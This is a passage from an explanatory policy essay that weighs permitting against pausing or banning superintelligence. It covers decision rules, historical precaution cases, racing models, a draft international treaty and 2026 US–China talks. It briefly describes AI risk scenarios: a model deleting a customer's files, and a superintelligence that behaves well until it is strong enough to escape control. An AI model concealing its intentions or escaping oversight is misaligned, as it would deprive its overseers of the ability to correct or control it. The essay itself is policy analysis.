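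In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have too little basis to guide policy. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They oppose restrictions on who may build powerful AI, partly because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given system keeps falling. They also argue that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage.

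Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to improve resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm when it happens. Email providers can block fraudulent messages no matter which AI model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. These defences work even against someone who builds a system illegally, whom a licensing rule would not stop.

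Resilience is especially attractive when the probabilities are disputed, because many of the measures are worthwhile whoever is right. But people can recover only from harms that leave them alive and in control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly become powerful enough to threaten human survival or control, and they argue that if it doesn't, drastic restrictions would make society more fragile. They avoid giving a number for the risk, but their opposition to restrictions still depends on judging such a catastrophe unlikely. Someone who takes Irving's 50% seriously could support all of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience proposals and still want a pause.

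### One case with two catastrophes

The rules are easiest to compare when both options could end in disaster. Suppose that safe superintelligence would bring great benefits and protect humanity from an engineered pandemic that nothing else could stop, while unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone. The numbers below are relative to today's world.

| | No pandemic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, and superintelligence is safe | +20 | +20 |
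| Permit, and superintelligence is unsafe | −100 | −100 |
| Prevent | 0 | −60 |

The next table gives each rule's verdict, first with the pandemic included and then if the person applying the rule forgot about it. Expected value is calculated using a 10% chance of a pandemic.

| Rule | Pandemic included | Pandemic forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Permit if the risk from AI is below 22% | Permit if the risk from AI is below 17% |
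| Weak precautionary principle | No verdict | No verdict |
| Strong precautionary principle | Forbids both | Prevent |
| Sunstein's narrower principle | A close judgment, since both options risk catastrophe | Prevent, if the lost benefit is bearable |
| Maximin | Prevent, because −60 is better than −100 | Prevent, because 0 is better than −100 |
| Gardiner's principle | No verdict, because prevention guarantees no acceptable minimum | Prevent, if people can do without the benefit |
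| Minimax regret | Prevent, with a largest regret of 80 against 100 | Prevent, with a largest regret of 20 against 100 |
| Weitzman's argument | Same as expected value, because the losses have a limit | Same as expected value |
| Proactionary principle | Permit, unless opponents can justify a restriction | The same |
| Permissionless innovation | Permit, unless there is a compelling case of serious harm | The same |
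| Resilience | Permit, and strengthen defences against both dangers | Permit, and strengthen defences against AI |

Leaving out the pandemic means assuming that a ban would keep the world as it is now. The strong precautionary principle, Sunstein's narrower principle and Gardiner's principle depend most on this assumption. All three can support prevention if we make it, but otherwise the first two no longer clearly do and Gardiner's doesn't apply. Expected value depends on the assumption less, because a 10% chance of a pandemic raises the acceptable risk from AI by only five percentage points.

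Maximin and minimax regret favour prevention in both columns, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the pandemic would also kill everyone, both options would have a worst outcome of −100, so they would tie under maximin. When two options have similar downsides and one has a much better upside, Sunstein suggests choosing the one with the better upside, which here is permission. Minimax regret would also favour permission if the benefit of safe superintelligence were more than 40 instead of 20, since the largest regret from prevention would then exceed 100.

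The pandemic doesn't affect the proactionary principle or permissionless innovation, because both start from a freedom to build, whatever the forecast. They depend on whose freedom is the starting point. Häggström, who insists on consent, could say that people have a right to be free from a risk they never accepted. On that view, companies would be the ones interfering with other people and would have to justify what they do.

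## See how earlier decisions to prevent or permit turned out

In the dispute over the burden of proof, Thierer cites comic books and video games, which frightened people and did little harm, while supporters of precaution cite asbestos. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A century later, Britain decided to ban the last type still in use. By then, past exposure was killing about 3,000 people there a year. These examples show that societies can be too cautious or too permissive. Measuring how often each mistake happens would require a fair sample of decisions, and neither of the two best-known collections is one.

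### Counting false alarms and late warnings

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 cases that others had called false alarms against later scientific reviews, to see where regulation had turned out to be needless. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. They found that regulation had been needless in only four of the 88. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, lists the verdict on every case.

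| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

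Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions. But they counted a case as a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Of the 64 cases they classed as real risks, disputed or false alarms, 4 were false alarms. If half of the disputed cases proved harmless, that number would rise to 20, or 31%.

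Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to how they identified real risks. For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Cox argues that such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real.

Their definition also misses many cases of wrongful prevention, because a technology can carry a real risk and still do more good than harm. The insecticide DDT is on the list as a real risk, but that doesn't settle whether restricting it caused more deaths, through malaria, than it prevented.

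Two of the four genuine false alarms didn't involve stopping a technology. In 1971, American officials had farmers plant extra corn because they expected a crop disease to return. In 1976, the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and suspended the campaign after some recipients developed a rare nerve disease. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept open the option of vaccinating later. In the third case, saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label.

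Food irradiation is the only case that closely resembles wrongly preventing a technology. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no more foods until the 1980s, when international reviews found the process safe. Shoppers' reluctance to buy irradiated food probably limited its use more than the rules did.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 cases of the opposite mistake, in which people treated something as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The editors chose well-known hazards, including asbestos, whose effects had become clear enough to judge how governments had responded. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. The editors also invited industry representatives to suggest examples of false alarms, but found none of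 them suitable.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more cases of late responses, such as those to lead in petrol and mercury poisoning, and a chapter by Hansen and Tickner on false alarms. An editorial team chose the topics with help from scientific advisers.

These volumes are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades. They can't show how often this happens, because the editors chose cases where it did. Hansen and colleagues started from complaints about regulation, so the four errors they found among 88 cases don't give the error rate of regulators either.

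### Drug approval, where both mistakes have numbers

Drug regulators come closer to a fair comparison because they set an error rate before each trial. The usual American standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, and trials are usually large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

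A trial of that size would produce the following errors if regulators changed only the standard.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting an effective one |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 28% |
| 2.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 2% |

Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones. Loosening the standard from 2.5% to 25% lets through about 22 more useless drugs and 18 more effective ones. The looser standard is better if rejecting an effective drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

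In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated these harms from data on the burden of different diseases, then calculated the standard that would minimise the expected total. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best standard was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By these estimates, the present standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too loose for prostate cancer. The paper's 2015 version also gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

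These results support Bostrom's view that people who are dying should accept more risk. But a regulator can approve a dangerous drug for cancer patients alone, which isn't possible with superintelligence.

Researchers have also tried to measure how approval decisions turned out. A 1992 law let American drug companies pay fees for faster reviews. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and their colleagues estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The published version, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), calls the second figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law was responsible for every withdrawal and that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

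Even so, the figure was probably too low, because the calculation relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004. In 2005, David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of those cases were fatal, and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, then Vioxx alone took between 630,000 and 1 million years of life, at least twice the estimated gain from faster reviews.

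Another official at the agency dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a model, and regulators might have approved Vioxx even without the 1992 law. But if Graham was roughly right, the harm from one rare mistake outweighed the benefits of years of good decisions, which a count of mistakes alone would not show.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

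Researchers appear to have obeyed this voluntary moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

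Scientists then tested the fear in a high-security laboratory by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Starting in 1979, the National Institutes of Health substantially relaxed its guidelines, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. No known epidemic has come from this kind of research.

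The original worry was therefore largely a false alarm, but the moratorium did little harm and gave scientists time to agree on precautions. The guidelines that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a secure British laboratory at Porton Down, where contaminated samples ruined the experiment. A rival team avoided the restrictions by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't yet cover.

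### Nuclear power

Preventing a technology does far more harm when people use something deadly instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with such plants would kill about 190 people a year. After about 21 years, the deaths would equal the 4,000 early cancer deaths projected from Chernobyl.

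The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million more. His estimate assumes that reactors would have kept spreading as quickly as in the 1960s and that their costs would have kept falling.

People disagree about how much regulation caused the slowdown. Some critics blame public fear and strict rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that the American industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety rules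 were one of several reasons for rising construction costs, along with falling productivity on building sites.

Hansen and Tickner are right that a regulator shouldn't take all the blame for reactors that investors had abandoned. But they accuse critics of defining risk too narrowly, while offering no estimate of the deaths from coal.

Germany is a clearer example of wrongful prevention, because it closed reactors that were already running. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that burning extra fossil fuels as a result killed about 1,100 people a year. Even the largest estimates of the benefits from fewer accidents and less waste were far smaller than the cost. Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023, although it was short of Russian gas.

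California's restraint has also lasted. A 1976 state law forbade new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Half a century later, the United States still has no permanent repository for it, so the law has worked more like a ban than a pause.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living cells could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might have trouble fighting it, antibiotics might not work, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

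In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warnings to 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China later funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. He knows of no group now trying to build a mirror organism, and experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years.

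The difficulty is deciding what else to forbid. Mirror versions of proteins could make good medicines because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and progress in both fields could eventually let someone build a mirror cell. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. These parts would remain available if only the finished organism were banned, but banning them too would mean losing some of the medicines.

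Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict mirror life research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Policymakers are at an earlier stage, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, still has to explain to them what mirror life is.

Two years of restraint is encouraging, but it is a weak test because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. If restraint lasts, people may also never find out whether the warning was correct.

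### How closely AI resembles these cases

The three cases differ from AI in ways that affect both how long restraint lasts and what people learn from it.

| Technology | Who could build it | Commercial value | Visibility | Small accidents first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A small academic community | Little at the time | Easy to hide, but scientists usually published | Likely |
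| Nuclear power | Governments and large utilities | Large, but costs were rising | Reactors are hard to hide | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Some for the parts, little for the organism | Easy to hide in a laboratory | Possibly not |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies and many followers | Enormous | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them isn't | Yes with today's systems, possibly not with superintelligence |

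Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he wrote that most of the scientists in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas by 2008 many worked for companies with commercial interests. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, so the moratorium ended before much money was at stake. AI companies already have investors and customers, and data centres to pay for. The recombinant DNA moratorium is therefore weak evidence that they would pause voluntarily.

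Nuclear power is better evidence that restraint can last despite commercial pressure, but utilities could burn coal instead and often saved money by doing so. A company that gave up superintelligence would have a comparable alternative only if narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits. Mirror bacteria pose the danger most similar to that of superintelligence, since a single release might be irreversible. But scientists can decide not to create them without giving up an existing business.

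The cases also give mixed support to Grace's view that somebody would eventually restart AI development after a halt. Biologists resumed most of their work within a year, but Germany has closed all its reactors.

The comparison between AI and earlier technologies is weakest when it comes to learning from accidents. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor's core but killed nobody, so engineers could study what went wrong and improve other plants. Biologists could expose mice to altered bacteria without endangering everyone. AI developers can learn in the same way from a model that deletes a customer's files, but they may learn much less from such accidents about a superintelligence that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control.

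### The mistake that no record can contain

People can study only the technologies that humanity has survived, because nobody would be left to study one that killed everyone. Every sample of past decisions therefore lacks the worst outcome of wrongly permitting a technology, however carefully researchers choose their cases.

This would make the record unreliable even if survivors could learn from their own survival in the ordinary way. Suppose humanity had permitted 100 technologies, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving them all would be

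0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%,

so the record would probably contain no sign of the danger. Yet with 8.2 billion people alive, each decision would carry an expected loss of 8.2 million lives, over a hundred times the highest estimate for Vioxx.

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that past risks were low. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people looking back will underestimate extinction risks, because they can only observe a past that they survived. Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival is still a reason to think the risks were low. If Thomas is right, the record is strong evidence that past technologies didn't each carry a 50% risk of extinction, but it can't rule out a 0.1% risk from each. Either way, the record is of little use for judging the risk from superintelligence, which nobody has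 tried to build before.

The record of past decisions also lacks the worst kind of wrongful prevention. For instance, no society has yet discovered that an old ban kept it from finding a cure for ageing. But people would still be alive to discover such a mistake and lift the ban.

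## Test whether a ban or pause on advanced AI would hold

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that developers would obey a ban or pause. Preventing the risk from superintelligence requires every capable developer to hold back, because any one of them could create it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

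### Why one mistaken developer is enough

Suppose five developers could each launch a superintelligence that is in fact unsafe. All of them want what is best for humanity, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the launch safe. The chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It can arise even if nobody is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. With twenty developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 88%. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

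If the five developers agreed to follow a majority vote, a wrongful launch would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of one would fall below 1%. The chance falls that far only if their mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they might all be wrong at once, and the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

Developers who can't hold a vote can require stronger evidence before launching. In one version of the model, a lone developer should launch whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four developers, each should launch only if its estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

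The curse also applies to someone who acts alone to stop others. If five governments could each block a safe system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto that five countries hold in the United Nations Security Council. A government that sabotages a foreign data centre on its own judgment is in the same position. The curse is therefore a reason to decide jointly, whether the decision is to permit or prevent the technology.

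*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is a good one against a general rule of conformity, but it has less force for superintelligence, because society could have survived a mistake by Ellsberg and might not survive one about superintelligence.

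### Whether rivals have to race

Rival countries also have selfish reasons to go first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They first accept what supporters of a race believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it could let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that rivals are racing or probably will. They later question whether AGI could bring such dominance and whether rivals are racing or probably will.

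The table gives the value of each outcome to each country. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| What the two countries do | According to supporters of racing | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

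In the middle column, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because it leaves less time for safety research and makes war more likely. For instance, a country might attack to stop its rival from getting AGI first, and making the AI safe would not remove that danger. They also assign a lower value to racing when the other country doesn't, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model or attack the data centre that runs it.

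Racing now gains a country nothing if its rival holds back. But it still gains something if the rival races, so the argument works only if a country can influence what its rival does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back if you do, and *r* the chance that it holds back if you race. If we treat the rankings as real quantities, holding back is worth 3*q*, and racing is worth

3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*.

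If the rival always races when you do, *r* is zero and holding back is better whenever *q* is above one third. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on yours, *q* equals *r* and holding back is never better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that countries can influence whether their rivals race to build advanced AI. Racing convinces a rival that it must race too, while a country that holds back can offer an agreement with inspections and sanctions. It could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, but they worry that this could escalate into war, especially if a government wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system.

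Tan reaches the opposite conclusion by starting with the race already under way, when holding back no longer prevents a catastrophe. Let *p* again be the probability of a catastrophe, *D* the loss to each rival and *V* the prize for launching first, and let *I* be the cost of launching. If the loser gets nothing, each rival wants to launch first when

(1 − *p*)*V* > *I*,

but a launch has a positive expected value for the winner only when

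(1 − *p*)*V* > *I* + *pD*.

With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a launch cost of 10 and a loss of 100 if the catastrophe happens, each rival would launch for any prize above 12.5, even though it should expect to lose by launching unless the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, each rival would still launch for any prize above 12.5, but it should expect to lose unless the prize is above 262.5.

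Concern about safety can make this worse. Suppose a developer puts the risk from its own system at 20% and from its rival's at 30%. It expects that going first would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, so it would launch however small the prize. Both rivals may believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In this example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which launching is worthwhile for the two rivals together. It is hard to see who could enforce such a guarantee against a winner strong enough to dominate everyone. Inspections would also help while both sides were far from launching. Closer to launch, though, the slower rival could learn from them that it was about to lose, and launch unsafely in response. An agreement therefore has to stop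 both sides well before either is ready to launch.

### What the draft treaty limits and how it would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed plan for a ban or pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, under pressure if necessary. The plan's main limits are on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that creates an AI model.

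| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips together (worth about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would undermine monitoring | Banned |
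| Using existing models, and building narrow tools such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Inspectors could check these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors with physical access would then check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Research is much easier to hide than a data centre, but the drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could therefore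 interview them and encourage colleagues to report violations. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first, then attempts to disrupt their projects.

Much of the document explains why less demanding plans would fail. A limit on computing power alone would soon become useless, because better methods have cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 10²² operations and would no longer need approval. The drafters therefore want to restrict research as well, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. They reject tracking only newly made chips because a secret project could use old ones.

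The drafters also reject licensing, because neither regulators nor developers know how to make superintelligence safe. Better defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, might arrive too late to protect against new biological weapons. A short pause in which AI systems did most of the safety research would depend on systems that may not be trustworthy or capable enough. But the drafters accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

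These arguments are strong if safety research will take decades, but much weaker if a few years would be enough. The plan also leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and its drafters acknowledge that a government abandoning the treaty could quickly use those chips to resume developing advanced AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a government by a decade or more, but would also end many existing uses of the chips.

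The drafters thought their plan would be enough if governments adopted it immediately. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. If companies have already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would need to control how people use it as well as what companies train next.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom, who favours a short pause just before launch, lists fourteen ways that a pause or a campaign for one could backfire, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Most fall into five groups.

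The first problem is bad timing. Bostrom shares the worry that a false alarm would make people less willing to pause later. The draft treaty answers that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that stopping afterwards is harder. This is a good reason to stop before an unusually large step, but it doesn't show how many years before. The drafters also propose starting with measures that take little effort, such as sharing information, so that little would be wasted if the alarm proved premature.

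A pause could also shift the development of advanced AI to other actors. Companies might relocate to less careful countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces, leaving the most powerful AI in military hands with less public oversight. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but less so to a treaty that binds governments as well as companies. Bostrom agrees that a verified international prohibition might avoid some of this militarisation. Signatories could still cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in a worse conflict than before.

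If hardware and algorithms both keep improving during a pause, developers could use the build-up to make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. At the recent rate of threefold improvement a year, training would become 243 times as efficient in five years. A research ban that cut the rate to one and a half times a year would reduce this to about eight times. But the draft treaty doesn't stop companies from making chips, so some of the build-up would remain. The coalition could deal with it by raising the training limit in small steps.

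Bostrom also fears that enforcing a pause would require a powerful control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also expect inspectors to watch data centres and a small group of researchers, not the general public. That is reassuring only while dangerous training needs a data centre. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if better methods made such training possible on them, and they think it would be wrong to try.

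The last danger is that a pause never ends. Bostrom points out that the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to want to take the risk of ending it, because others who are young and healthy will replace them as they age. A short, fixed-term agreement would avoid this. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

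The voting rule would matter in a longer treaty because a halt could continue after it had served its purpose. If every member had to agree to lift the halt, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the halt would last too long 19% of the time with two members and 41% of the time with five. The draft treaty starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which keeps this risk fairly low but gives other countries little say.

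### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Any such treaty needs both the US and Chinese governments, which discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 without agreeing to limit it. They signed nothing after talks in Beijing in May (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Later that week, Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes their summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

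Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

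None of this restricts what anyone may train. The incident channel resembles the confidence-building measures the drafters would start with, so it is weak evidence that a first stage is possible. Xi's support for safety cooperation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in a halt, so China would have less to give up.

The US and Chinese governments are meanwhile in a dispute over chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington widened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The dispute was still unresolved after the leaders met, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

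Chip controls could help or hinder a pause. By slowing Chinese companies, they could extend the six months for which the United States might safely pause alone. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country in a race to refuse limits on its own AI and try to slow its rivals, and American policy in November included both. That policy may persuade China that it has to race too. The draft treaty also relies on export controls, but China would help enforce them against countries that didn't join. The current controls could still help a pause if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for inspections.

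### Compare permission with a pause that might fail

A failed pause can be worse than no pause, because people pay for it and a less careful developer may take the lead. Let *h* be the chance that the pause holds, *s* the share of the risk it removes if it does, and *w* the share by which the risk rises if it fails. Let *c* be the combined cost of delay and enforcement, which people pay either way. As before, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the benefit if there is none. When *hs* is larger than (1 − *h*)*w*, the pause is better than permission if the probability of catastrophe is above

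*c* / [(*hs* − (1 − *h*)*w*)(*L* + *B*)].

The earlier example had a loss of 100, a benefit of 10, a combined cost of 2, and a pause that removed 30% of the risk. The table shows how high the risk must be for that pause to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the pause holds | Failure leaves the risk unchanged | Failure raises the risk by a tenth | Failure raises the risk by three tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
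| 100% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 50% | 12% | 18% | Never worthwhile |
| 25% | 24% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of breaking the pause, it has a 59% chance of holding. If failure would raise the risk by a tenth, the pause is worthwhile only when the risk is above 13%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support a pause that is sure to hold but oppose this one. Someone who agrees with Irving's estimate of 50% should support both.

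In the cells marked "never worthwhile", the pause adds at least as much risk as it removes, on average. A larger possible catastrophe can't make such a pause worthwhile, and usually makes it worse. So people who fear extinction most have the strongest reason to oppose a pause that would probably collapse and leave a less careful developer in the lead.

A pause is also easier to keep than a ban because it is shorter. Suppose each has a 5% chance of collapsing every year. A two-year pause then holds 90% of the time, but a ban survives its first twenty years only 36% of the time. If failure raises the risk by a tenth, the threshold for the pause rises only from 6% to 7%. The ban needs a different calculation. Enforcing it costs 1 either way, but people give up the benefit of 10 only if it holds. If we treat a collapse at any point in those twenty years as an immediate failure, the ban is better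 than permission when the risk is above

(1 + 0.36 × 10) / [(0.36 − 0.64 × 0.1) × 110] = 14%,

compared with 10% for a ban that is sure to hold. The pause keeps this advantage only if two years of safety research would really remove 30% of the risk.

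## Decide who must prove what, and when permission is given or withdrawn

A pause reduces risk only if people learn something during it, and someone must then decide whether they have learned enough to end it. A law that imposes a pause, or any other restriction, should therefore specify who must supply the evidence and what happens if nobody can.

### The same ignorance, opposite results

The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and the decision goes against it if it fails. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. But since 1994, the Food and Drug Administration has had to show that a dietary supplement is dangerous before removing it from sale. Companies sold ephedra, a herbal stimulant, as a slimming aid until the agency banned it in 2004, after reports had linked it to about 155 deaths. If the law had treated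 ephedra as a new drug, its makers would have needed good trials before selling any.

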